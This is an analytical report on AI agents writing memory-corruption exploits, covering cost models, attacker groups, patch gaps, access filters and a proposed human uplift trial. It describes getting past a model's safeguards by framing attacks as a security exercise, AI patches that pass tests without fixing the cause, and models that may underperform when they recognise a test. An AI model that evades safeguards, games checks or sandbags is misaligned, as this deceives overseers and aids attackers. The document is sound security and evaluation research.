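Many attackers already had enough exploits. ITPro describes a criminal who used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in under six hours. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked attackers whose AI agents broke into several kinds of system using standard tools. Even the zero-day that Google announced in May required a stolen password. AI saved these attackers time on work that didn't involve memory corruption.

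This makes a change in exploit writing hard to see in the total number of attacks. If a share q of attacks depends on memory-corruption exploits and AI multiplies those attacks by k, the total grows by a factor of

1 + q(k − 1).

Suppose a tenth of the 31% of breaches that start with a software vulnerability involve memory corruption, so memory corruption's share of all breaches, q, is 3.1%. If AI tripled the number of memory-corruption attacks, the total would rise by only about 6%, which is too small to distinguish from normal year-to-year variation. Flat totals are therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed, and a doubling of all attacks would almost certainly have another main cause.

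Writing the exploit is clearly the bottleneck for some attackers. The operators behind the 414 addresses in GreyNoise's PHP data knew of a famous bug with a public fix and had plenty of targets, but nearly all of them seem to have lacked a working exploit. Many could presumably have asked an AI agent for one, though it isn't known how many did or which models they could get. The group that attacked the firewalls had a working exploit for the same bug, and within four days of the fix it was inside a network affiliated with the US government.

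## Who gains most from cheaper exploits

Among attackers, organised criminals gain most when exploits become easier to write, because they come closest to having everything else an attack needs. They have money, victims and ways to profit from a break-in, but few employ people who can write memory-corruption exploits. States already employ such people, and beginners lack much more than an exploit. Defenders can also gain by using the same models to find and fix bugs, but only if the fixes reach the machines that need them.

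| Group | Main limit before | Do cheap exploits remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| States and exploit firms | Number of expert developers | Largely, but using an exploit inside a guarded network is still hard |
| Organised criminals | Few exploit developers | Yes, for many recently fixed bugs |
| Unskilled individuals | Skill, money and knowledge of targets | Only in part |
| Defenders | Time to check, repair and update | They help with checking, much less with the rest |

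### States and exploit firms

An intelligence agency with good exploit developers can already write exploits, so it mainly gains the capacity to produce more of them. According to Anthropic, the scarcity of reverse-engineering expertise has historically slowed exploit development more than any other step.

Heelan predicts that token throughput, not the number of hackers, will limit such a group. This prediction depends on two features of exploit development. An agent can search for a solution by itself, using a copy of the target and well-understood tools, and a program can check each attempt quickly and accurately. A group that wants more exploits can therefore buy more tokens instead of recruiting. In the QuickJS tests, spending more on tokens kept producing solutions as the tasks got harder, and Heelan reached the limit of the budget before the limit of the models' ability.

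The difference is easiest to see in two formulas:

exploits per month with people = experts × 30 ÷ days per exploit

exploits per month with agents = monthly budget ÷ cost per exploit.

Ten experts who each take 22 days per exploit, the median in Ablon's data, produce about 14 exploits a month. Shehada and Qian's Android exploits cost $1,692 each, including failures, so 14 of those cost about $24,000. To double its output, a government would need either ten more experts or another $24,000, and it can find the money much faster. The targets aren't comparable, though, and an agent's cost per exploit would rise as it used up the easier bugs.

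Tokens are also getting cheaper. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that 100 million tokens in its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about $46 and $1.19 with the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, respectively. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far into the network, so these aren't prices for the same work. Still, if the main limit on attackers is the cost of tokens, poorer groups can now afford many attempts.

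Heelan is less confident about the rest of an attack, because an agent can't do all of the searching offline. Breaking into a network, moving between machines, keeping access and stealing data all require some trial and error on the victim's systems. One mistake there can expose the whole operation, and buying more tokens won't give the attacker another chance.

Heelan suggests watching site reliability engineering, the legitimate job of keeping companies' live systems running. It poses the same problem, because an agent that deletes the main database can't try again. If companies start selling agents that fully automate this job, agents can probably handle a victim's network too. As of January 2026, Heelan knew of no company that had fully automated it.

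Agents have since made progress on live attacks. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. AISI notes that its own simulated networks lack active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts, so success there doesn't settle Heelan's question. The PaperCut campaign had real victims, but *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) reports that half of them were schools, whose networks are rarely among the best guarded. For a state that wants to stay inside a foreign ministry's network for a year, skilled operators may now be scarcer than exploit developers.

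Firms that sell exploits gain from cheaper production only while their customers can't produce exploits themselves. Their existing exploits can also lose their value suddenly, because if a software maker uses AI to find and fix the underlying bug, the exploit stops working on updated machines. Firms that can still exploit targets where AI agents fail are the most likely to do well.

### Criminals and the patch gap

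Most attacks target known vulnerabilities that companies haven't yet patched, according to Axios. This suits criminals, because they seldom need one particular victim and can attack whoever updates last. But they often lacked someone who could turn a patch into an exploit.

Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could write exploits from Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). Given only the information available when each version came out, the model compromised all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. It built a web page that read a file from the visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything.

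Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12. In one case it used a memory bug to read and change memory inside the browser. Firefox's protections still kept it from the file, so it added stages until the attack worked. All the attacks on the most recent versions combined a newly fixed bug with a separate, unpublished one. Mozilla fixed the unpublished bug on October 27, after Epoch reported it.

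The $1,000 leaves out the cost of getting started. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. Spread over six versions, that is about $17,000 each. An attacker wouldn't need all of Epoch's experiments but would need some of them. The number of victims required to cover the cost is

n = C ÷ v,

where C is the attacker's spending and v is the average profit per victim. If stolen passwords bring in $10 a victim, an exploit that costs $1,000 pays for itself after 100 victims, and the full $100,000 after 10,000. Firefox has about 200 million users. A criminal group could plausibly cover either figure, and it would pay the starting cost only once.

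Epoch designed the test to resemble an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. That description fits the information given to the model better than it fits the people running the test, who could build the environment and afford to experiment. The result is therefore very good evidence that a competent criminal group could attack Firefox this way, but weaker evidence that a beginner could.

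Faster releases give attackers less time to exploit a bug after its fix becomes public, but can still leave them enough. The Decoder reports that when Mythos Preview worked from Firefox fixes earlier in the year, its first exploit was ready 18 days before the repaired version shipped. Firefox and Chrome now both release updates every week. A fix that becomes public just after one release may still wait seven days for the next, and GLM-5.3 needed no more than two days to produce an exploit. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship.

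Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although Epoch spent about $100,000 on those too. This tempers Heelan's argument, since a large number of tokens produced no exploit. Ament and colleagues caution that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might have succeeded. On these results, a criminal with $100,000 would have profited from attacking Firefox but not Chrome.

### Individuals without the skill

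For a beginner, $1,000 is a lot to spend on something that may not work. AI agents can already guide beginners through easier hacking tasks, but a beginner with a finished browser exploit still has to get victims to visit the malicious page, handle the stolen data, turn it into money and avoid arrest. Criminal groups already have people who do these things.

In *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, Townsend (2026) reports a broader concern about automation and scale. But an attacker with few resources may still be quite skilled. A good programmer who works alone and has never had three spare weeks to write an exploit could gain a great deal. Someone with no skill probably gains more from buying a criminal group's packaged tool than from running an AI agent.

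### The defenders' case

Defenders have more bugs than they can deal with, and they can't tell from a crash alone which ones are security risks. When Claude Opus 4.6 searched Firefox, it found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser while Anthropic's team was still checking and reporting its first vulnerability. Mozilla asked Anthropic to submit all the crashes in bulk, even though Anthropic wasn't sure that every one had security implications. Most of the 112 reports sent to Mozilla probably described ordinary bugs, since the search produced only 22 recognised vulnerabilities.

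A working exploit shows that a bug is dangerous, and Wang and colleagues give this kind of severity check as a defensive use of their benchmark. A maintainer can safely move a bug to the top of the list if an agent exploits it, but an agent's failure to exploit a bug doesn't make it safe to ignore.

A repair also protects everyone who installs it from that bug, an advantage no single attack has. After fixing 271 Firefox bugs that Mythos Preview had found, Mozilla argued that attackers had long benefited from bugs that people could find but automated tools couldn't. An attacker could spend months of expert effort looking for just one. Mozilla said that finding all such bugs cheaply "erodes the attacker's long-term advantage" (quoted in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*).

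How well this works depends on how thorough the defenders are. Suppose they have fixed a share f of a program's exploitable bugs, and an attacker independently finds k bugs from the original set. The chance that at least one of them still works is

1 − f^k.

If defenders have fixed 95% of the bugs, an attacker who finds ten has a 40% chance of holding a usable one. At 99%, the chance is 10%. The chance is lower if both sides use similar models, because they will tend to find the same bugs and the defenders may find them first. It is higher if the attacker's model finds bugs the defenders' model misses.

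Defenders can break a chain of bugs without fixing every bug in it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes using AI to look for ways out of the browser's sandbox, which fuzzers are notoriously bad at finding. The search could start from the assumption that an attacker had already taken over the sandboxed part. Closing one way out can break many exploits that depend on it. Ament and colleagues expect the October 27 fix to make future attacks on Firefox harder for a similar reason.

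### Whether AI repairs as well as it attacks

The defenders' case is weaker if AI makes bugs easier to find but not to fix. Three security executives told Otto in March that AI was already finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them (*Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, 2026). In *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, Mathias Payer also predicts a flood of valid reports that will be tough for developers at first, and calls automatic patching the essential problem to solve.

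Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, had agents both attack and repair the same 209 publicly disclosed memory-safety bugs:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Repairs that succeeded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 (96%) | 178 (85%) | 11 points in favour of attack |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 (80%) | 120 (57%) | 22 points in favour of attack |
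| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 (77%) | 175 (84%) | 7 points in favour of repair |

The advantage for repair in the last row could be due to chance. The change from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.5 is more worrying for defenders, because the newer model succeeded at 40 more attacks but only three more repairs. The gap between attack and repair was also especially wide for some kinds of bug. Opus 4.7 successfully attacked all 20 use-after-free bugs but repaired 11.

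An attack counted as successful if the agent's input reproduced the observable signs of the exploit, which is probably closer to triggering a bug than to using it to gain control. GPT-5.5 succeeded at 96% of these attacks but exploited only 13% of the bugs in ExploitGym. The comparison therefore seems to overstate what attackers would gain from the same bugs. The test for repairs was also lenient, because a patch passed if the program still built and the signs of the exploit went away.

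Heldt and colleagues also used five private software environments so that agents could not look up published solutions. Some contained real, still unfixed vulnerabilities that the researchers had disclosed privately. Across seven AI systems, agents scored higher on repair in two environments and on attack in three. In two of those three, no agent earned credit for a repair. Attack and repair had different scoring rules, so the size of the gap means little. The researchers also keep the types of flaw secret, so some may not be memory corruption.

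Many repairs also failed to stop other exploits. The researchers looked at 524 points at which a defending agent's work had stopped the original exploit, and another exploit still succeeded at 92 of them (18%), though some of those repairs were unfinished. In a separate contest, the attacking agent could read each repair before responding, and it won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. However, the attacker also won whenever a repair broke the program, and Heldt and colleagues can't say how many of the 115 wins were successful attacks on a patch that looked sound.

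The security company 1Password used a stricter test. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious vulnerabilities, including ones in Chrome and the Linux kernel. A patch succeeded only if it closed every known way to exploit the vulnerability without wrongly changing the program's behaviour, and few succeeded. The models often protected only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that satisfied the tests but left the underlying cause unfixed. Some patches subtly changed the program's behaviour.

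Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that highly automated repair is currently more likely to cause new problems or hide old ones than to fix the vulnerability. That may be too pessimistic for ordinary bugs. They chose six vulnerabilities with complicated official fixes, several weren't memory corruption, and AI models did much of the grading. But their result conflicts less than it seems to with GPT-5.5's 85% success rate in Heldt and colleagues' study, because a patch that stops the crash without removing its cause would pass Heldt and colleagues' test and fail Mierczuk and colleagues'.

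Heelan's point about checking solutions helps explain why repair is harder to automate. One successful run proves that an exploit works, but no single run can prove that a repair blocks every exploit without affecting the rest of the program, so a skilled engineer still has to read the repair. If agents continue to need an engineer for repairs but not for exploits, more tokens will help attackers more than defenders.

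### Fixes that arrive late or never

Even a good patch protects only those who have installed it. IT teams often have to test an update first in case it crashes their systems, and many updates need downtime. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a future in which organisations use AI agents to patch the software they run, without waiting for the vendor. That would shorten the wait, but an organisation that doesn't know the code well would struggle to notice a patch that looks right but isn't.

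Some vulnerable equipment will never be patched. A home router may keep running for years after its maker stops issuing updates, and a factory may be unable to replace a controller without replacing the machine it controls. An exploit for such a device keeps working, so an attacker can write it once and use it on every copy still in use. AI has put the owners of these devices at greater risk and done little to help them.

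Defenders' success can also help attackers. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Each published fix protects people who update, but attackers can use it as a clue for attacking people who don't. As exploits become easier to build, risk therefore shifts from people who update quickly to people who update slowly.

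Keeping fixes secret for longer may not solve this. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an open-source maintainer whose agents found an exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about", before the patch was public. Open-source projects usually coordinate a fix among several people before releasing it, and a hint leaked from any of those conversations could now be enough to find an exploit.

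### Rules about who can use the models

AI companies can try to limit the benefit to defenders. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program vet researchers, then switch off the filters that normally block hacking requests. Wang and colleagues ran ExploitGym under these programmes, then turned OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5.

The filters stopped every exploit attempt. In 88.2% of cases, they blocked the agent before it used any tools. In the others, the agent made an average of 4.4 requests to the model and was still exploring when the filter stopped it. The models' own refusals stopped far fewer attempts. With the filters off, GPT-5.4 declined to continue on 36 of the 898 tasks.

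This is strong evidence that filters stop people who ask openly, which probably includes many beginners. Wang and colleagues used their ordinary prompts and did not try to disguise the task, so the test doesn't show how well the filters would work against a determined attacker. Filters also can't stop a criminal who has stolen an approved user's login.

Filters also stop defenders who haven't been vetted, because an honest maintainer checking a bug makes much the same request as an attacker. Large companies can get approval more easily than volunteers can, so strict rules mainly benefit large organisations. A commenter on Schneier's post quotes a maintainer of the OCaml language as saying that "mom and pop" maintainers lack access to the best models and that the OCaml team would like it.

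Access rules give defenders roughly as much time as open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. AISI points out that once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can often remove the model's trained refusals. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months in October.

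GLM-5.3 shows how short defenders' head start can be. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the model to find vulnerabilities and at first gave access only to selected security partners. By early September anyone could download it. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the model produced exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for April's Mythos Preview.

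Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed on protected Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, but Epoch's experience supports their finding. Ament and colleagues described their Firefox work to the model as a security exercise and met no refusals from any company hosting the model.

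Blanco also reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks the case for banning open models is weaker because, by October 6, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3, whose weights had been out for more than a month. This is a fair reply to predictions of immediate disaster, though a month is a short time and victims usually can't tell which model wrote an exploit. Open weights also help defenders excluded by access rules, including volunteer maintainers.

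### Removing the bugs and hardening the machines

Programmers can prevent most memory-corruption bugs by using memory-safe languages. Rust's compiler, for example, rejects most code that could read or write the wrong memory, and checks while the program runs catch many of the remaining errors. Preventing these bugs leaves every attacker, from states to beginners, with less to gain from AI that makes exploits easier to write.

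But it works only where the unsafe code has been removed. PHP manages memory for the programmer, but the flaws of October 2026 were in the C program that runs PHP code. AI could make it cheaper to rewrite old C programs, but a rewrite has to preserve everything the original did, and the patches that Mierczuk and colleagues tested often failed to do this even though they were much smaller changes. Attackers could also still use flaws like PaperCut's, which had nothing to do with memory.

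In ExploitGym, the standard defences, which were mostly software, blocked a larger share of weaker models' exploits than of stronger models'. Hardware defences such as shadow stacks and memory tagging probably have a similar effect and most hinder attackers who have neither the best models nor experts to help. Calif, which had both, got past Apple's memory tagging in a week.

With better hardware, states would therefore keep more of their gain than criminals or beginners would. The improvements also come only with new devices, so they won't protect existing routers that no longer get updates.

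## What evidence would settle the question

Nobody has yet given the same memory-corruption bugs to people of different skill levels, some working with an AI agent and some without. Such a trial could directly measure how much skill an attacker still needs. A good precedent is a biology trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to work through the steps of producing a harmless virus. Half could use leading language models as well as the internet, and the other half had only the internet.

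### The people and the bugs

An exploit trial needs novices who have never written an exploit, professional programmers who write other kinds of software, and expert exploit developers. A randomly chosen half of each group would get an AI agent, and the rest would get the usual debuggers and the internet, with AI tools blocked. The agent should also attempt every bug alone, after a one-line request. If novices with the agent do no better than the agent alone, the novices are adding nothing. If experts with the agent do better than both the novices with the agent and the agent alone, skill still matters.

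The researchers should test participants' skill before assigning them to groups, since Basque and colleagues list their reliance on self-reported expertise as a limitation. Participants should also learn to use the agent first, or the trial may mostly measure unfamiliarity with AI. Hong and colleagues gave all their participants four hours of training before an independent statistician randomly assigned them. Even so, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image, although photographs of an experiment might have helped the model find mistakes.

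The bugs should be unpublished, so that neither a participant nor a model can reproduce a known exploit. Someone must also exploit each bug before the trial starts, to confirm that it is exploitable. A bug could qualify if either an agent or an outside team of experts had exploited it, because relying on only one of them would exclude bugs that only the other can exploit. The difficulty should vary widely, because nearly every novice would score zero on bugs hard enough to challenge an expert.

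All the target's normal mitigations should be on. Half of the attempts by people, and half of those by agents, should also face a shadow stack that blocks ROP. Nobody should attempt the same bug both with and without the shadow stack, since they would remember what they learned the first time. ExploitGym, built by Wang and colleagues, could supply much of the test setup. It lets researchers switch individual mitigations on and off, and separately give or withhold the trigger, the description of the bug and the fix.

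The biology trial's schedule would suit exploit writing quite well. Its 39 four-hour sessions gave participants 156 hours, a little more than the roughly 125 that experts in Ablon's data typically needed. Novices might need longer. If many of them were still finishing in the last week, that would show the deadline was too short.

### Success, quality and people who never finish

A program can run an exploit 100 times on fresh machines and count how often it works. Human judges need to assess other qualities, such as whether the exploit leaves the target running or relies on access that an attacker wouldn't have. The judges shouldn't know which participants had AI. In the biology trial, two coordinators collected the samples and mixed them together before anyone assessed them. Exploits are harder to disguise because models tend to write long, tidy comments. The researchers could remove the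 comments, then ask the judges to guess which exploits came from people with AI. If the judges guess much better than chance, the grading wasn't blind.

Some participants will drop out, and excluding them can change the result. In the biology trial, 25 people dropped out or missed too many sessions. With everyone included, 69% of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Among those who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, a significant difference. Hong and colleagues rightly based their main analysis on everyone they had assigned, because AI may affect who drops out, and those who stay can't be treated as two random groups.

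Completion times need the same care. Suppose that a trial lasts 30 days. Without AI, 20% of people finish, after ten days on average. With AI, 50% finish, after 12 days on average. Comparing only the finishers makes AI look slower. If everyone who didn't finish counts as taking the full 30 days, the averages are

without AI: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 26 days

with AI: 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 30 = 21 days.

Average exploit quality has this problem too, because AI might lower it by helping weaker participants produce a few poor exploits. A safer comparison is the share of all participants who produce an exploit that works at least 90% of the time.

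### How many people it would take

A large speed-up is easy to detect. If an agent and an expert were equally fast, the agent would beat the expert on all of eight bugs chosen in advance only once in 256 times. Finding out whether AI helps novices succeed takes more people. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from success rate p₁ to p₂, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs about

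n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

A rise from 20% to 50% takes 36 people per group. A rise from 5% to 15% takes 138.

But AI might help novices only because it helps everyone. To show that skill matters less than it did, a trial has to find that AI helps novices more than it helps experts. Statisticians call the difference between the two gains an interaction, and it is often smaller than the effect of AI itself. The sample-size formula still works if the top includes all four groups and the bottom is the square of the interaction:

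| Question | Success without AI → with AI | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do novices gain a lot? | 20% → 50% | 36 | 72 |
| Do novices gain a little? | 5% → 15% | 138 | 276 |
| Do novices gain more than experts, if experts gain nothing? | Novices 20% → 50%, experts 70% → 70% | 73 | 292 (146 experts) |
| Do novices gain more than experts, if experts gain a little? | Novices 20% → 50%, experts 70% → 80% | 154 | 616 (308 experts) |

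Data Colada, a blog about research methods, gives a similar rule. If a study needs 100 people to detect an effect in one group, showing that the effect is 70% smaller in a second group takes 800 people. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, considers a study with an 80% chance of detecting an average effect. That study has about a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large, and when it does find one, the estimate is typically more than three times too big.

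Those numbers assume the usual 5% significance level. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends 0.5% for new claims about AI, which would raise the first number from 36 to 61 and the second from 154 to 260.

A trial is unlikely to recruit 308 expert exploit developers. Basque and colleagues recruited 24 experts in reverse engineering, mostly through personal and professional connections, and people who can exploit a hardened kernel are probably rarer. With 12 experts in each group, and the experts' success rates from the table's last row, a trial could reliably detect an interaction only if it were about 49 points or larger, however many novices took part.

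The experts could instead each attempt several bugs, some with the agent and some without, in random order. If 24 experts attempted six bugs each, the trial would have 72 attempts with AI and 72 without, close to the 73 in the table's third row. The comparison is rough because attempts by one person aren't independent, and an expert may learn something from the agent that helps on a later bug. At two weeks per bug and $150 an hour, the experts' pay alone would come to about $1.7 million.

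A cheaper option is to test whether AI's effect differs between novices and ordinary programmers. Both are easy to find, so a trial could recruit 154 people for each of the four groups. The experts would serve as a benchmark, and the researchers should state plainly that its error bars are wide.

After trying out a protocol on volunteers, Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) that formal hypothesis tests don't make sense for uplift studies, which should instead describe how AI changes what people do. That is good advice for a study of 24 experts, whose screen recordings may reveal more than their average score. But a description of a novice succeeding with AI can't show whether that novice would have succeeded without it.

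### Results that would favour each position

The researchers should publish their thresholds before the trial begins, so that nobody can choose them to suit the results. These are reasonable ones:

| Claim | Counts for it | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI lets novices write exploits | Novices' success rate rises by at least 20 points | The trial rules out a rise of 10 points |
| AI narrows the gap between novices and experts | Novices gain at least 20 points more than experts | Experts gain more than novices |
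| The operator needs no expertise | With the agent, the trial rules out a 20-point lead for experts over novices | With the agent, experts lead novices by at least 20 points |
| AI only saves time | Experts' average time at least halves, and the trial rules out a 10-point gain for novices | Novices gain at least 20 points, even with plenty of time |
| Agents write exploits as well as experts do | The agent alone writes reliable exploits at least as often as experts without AI | The agent alone succeeds at least 20 points less often |
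| Agents depend on ROP more than experts do | Blocking ROP costs agents at least twice as large a share of their successes | It costs both about the same share |

A difference should count only if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero, and the trial rules out a gain of a given size only if the whole interval lies below that size. Many results, especially those that depend on the experts, will meet neither condition, and the researchers would then have to say that the trial hadn't settled the claim. They should report gains in odds as well as in percentage points, since experts have less room to improve.

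A larger trial makes a negative result more useful. If 5% of novices succeeded both with AI and without it, a trial with 138 people per group would give a 95% confidence interval of about −5 to +5 percentage points for the difference in success rates, which rules out a 10-point gain from AI. With 36 people per group, the interval would be about −10 to +10 points, just too wide to rule out that gain.

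A trial can be inconclusive if far fewer people succeed than expected, as happened in the biology trial. Hong and colleagues expected 19% of people to complete the main sequence without AI and 40% with it, and recruited enough people to detect that difference. Only nine of the 153 completed it, 6.6% of those without AI and 5.2% of those with it. The result was consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

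A pilot with real novices would have helped the trial. Recording partial progress did help, because it showed that people with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. An exploit trial could record partial progress using ExploitBench's 16 capabilities, though this would still be weaker evidence than finished exploits.

### Hard targets and active defenders

AI companies could reduce some of the uncertainty about the agents themselves without recruiting study participants. Heelan asks them to run agents against real, hard targets such as the Linux kernel and Firefox, using zero-days, and to publish how many tokens the agents used and how many exploits they produced. Heelan would accept a result of zero exploits, as long as the number of tokens is very large. Heelan argues that puzzles, synthetic tests and old bugs are weak evidence of this ability.

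A zero success rate is informative only if there were many attempts. If ten independent runs all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%. If 300 fail, it is probably below 1%. Heelan wants to see more reports like Epoch AI's of its unsuccessful $100,000 attempt on Chrome. Without them, the public record consists mainly of successes, which makes agents look better than they are.

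RAND asks for tests with active defenders, who can notice an attack and respond. Its researchers warn that these tests cost much more and that the results depend on how good the defenders are. In a trial, participants could develop an exploit offline and then get one attempt to use it on a machine that a security team was watching. Several teams should take turns, without knowing which attackers had AI. The defenders should have AI as well, since real ones increasingly do. AISI plans to add active defences to its tests, though its plans concern agents working alone.

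### What stands in the way

The results would soon be out of date. METR (2026) reports that the biology trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, and that four new frontier models came out while the study was running. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking task agents can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about sixfold in a year.

METR's post proposes running such trials twice a year, or continuously, with new participants joining as new models appear. A trial's results could also remain useful after the model it tested was obsolete. If novices with the agent did about as well as the agent alone, researchers could test each new model alone, in days, and treat its score as a reasonable estimate of what a novice could do with that model. They would need to check occasionally that the two results still matched.

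An AI model may change during a trial, even if the researchers mean to use a single version. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies. One, working on a cybersecurity study, had noticed that what was supposedly the same model was refusing more requests than before. The AI company would therefore have to guarantee access to one version, with its filters off, until the trial ended.

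Finding people willing to work without AI is also getting harder. METR (2026) repeated its study of experienced programmers in late 2025 and found that 30% to 50% of them were withholding some tasks from the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One finished none of the tasks where AI wasn't allowed. METR estimated that AI made returning participants 18% faster, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower, but thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. Exploit developers may behave the same way. Assigning everyone a fixed set of bugs would stop them from choosing tasks, but the experts who rely most on AI might still refuse to take part.

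Other participants might agree to work without AI and then use it anyway. McCaslin and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, point out that people in the control group can use commercial AI tools "after hours". Hong and colleagues supplied laptops that blocked AI and confined the work to the laboratory. Only four of the 76 people assigned to work without AI admitted to using it. An exploit trial could take the same precautions, though hacking experts might be harder to stop.

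Unlike the harmless virus, these materials are dangerous. A successful trial would produce working exploits for unfixed bugs and teach some novices to use them. The researchers would have to tell the software's makers about the bugs beforehand, keep the machines off the internet and finish before the fixes came out. They would also have to vet the participants, and anyone who passed would differ from a real attacker, whose motives and willingness to take risks are hard to reproduce in a trial. A bonus for each working exploit would at least give participants a financial motive.

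Secrecy makes existing results hard to use. Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed were never likely to be published, for commercial or security reasons. One interviewee complained that AI companies often don't report whether participants had a day or a week. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that only Anthropic runs uplift trials with biology experts, and that outsiders can't replicate them. Researchers running an exploit trial could keep the bugs secret until they were fixed but publish the trial's design, thresholds and success rates immediately.

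AI companies are the organisations most able to pay for a trial, but they might want to show that a model is powerful or that it is safe. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by AI companies, paid part of the biology trial's $1.9 million cost. Two funders sat on the trial's advisory board but had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main analysis in advance. ExploitGym had co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but its academic authors designed the benchmark and the experiments. Both arrangements are reasonable, though a contract that guarantees publication whatever the result would make a company-funded trial more trustworthy.

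### Weaker evidence that would still count

A trial of 72 novices would be worth running even without a group of experts. It couldn't show whether AI helps novices more than experts, but if the success rate on hardened targets rose from near zero without AI to 50% with it, most people would be convinced that AI lowers the skill needed. Using recently fixed bugs would remove much of the danger. Exploits for some of those bugs might be public, but the control group could look them up too.

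A test of agents working alone could also be persuasive if it left out the help that benchmarks usually give. The agent would get only the name of a program and a public advisory, and would have to obtain the program, set up a copy and trigger the bug before exploiting it. If it succeeded half the time after a one-line request, a novice using it could probably do about as well. Failure would be weaker evidence, since the agent might have succeeded with a person's help. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also warns that a model may underperform when it recognises a test.

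To measure how much time AI saves, someone could pay a few experts to exploit the 39 Firefox and Windows bugs from Anthropic's N-day study and record how long they take. Even two or three experts would provide a much better baseline for the agent than the history of WannaCry.

AI companies could learn about skilled users at little extra cost. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested studying products during staged releases. If more security researchers qualified for OpenAI's or Anthropic's vetted-access programme than the company could admit at once, it could choose the first group by lottery, then compare how many working exploits those admitted and those still waiting submitted to reward programmes over the next three months. Entrants would already know something about security, so the comparison would better show how much AI helps experts and serious amateurs than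 whether a beginner can now do their work.
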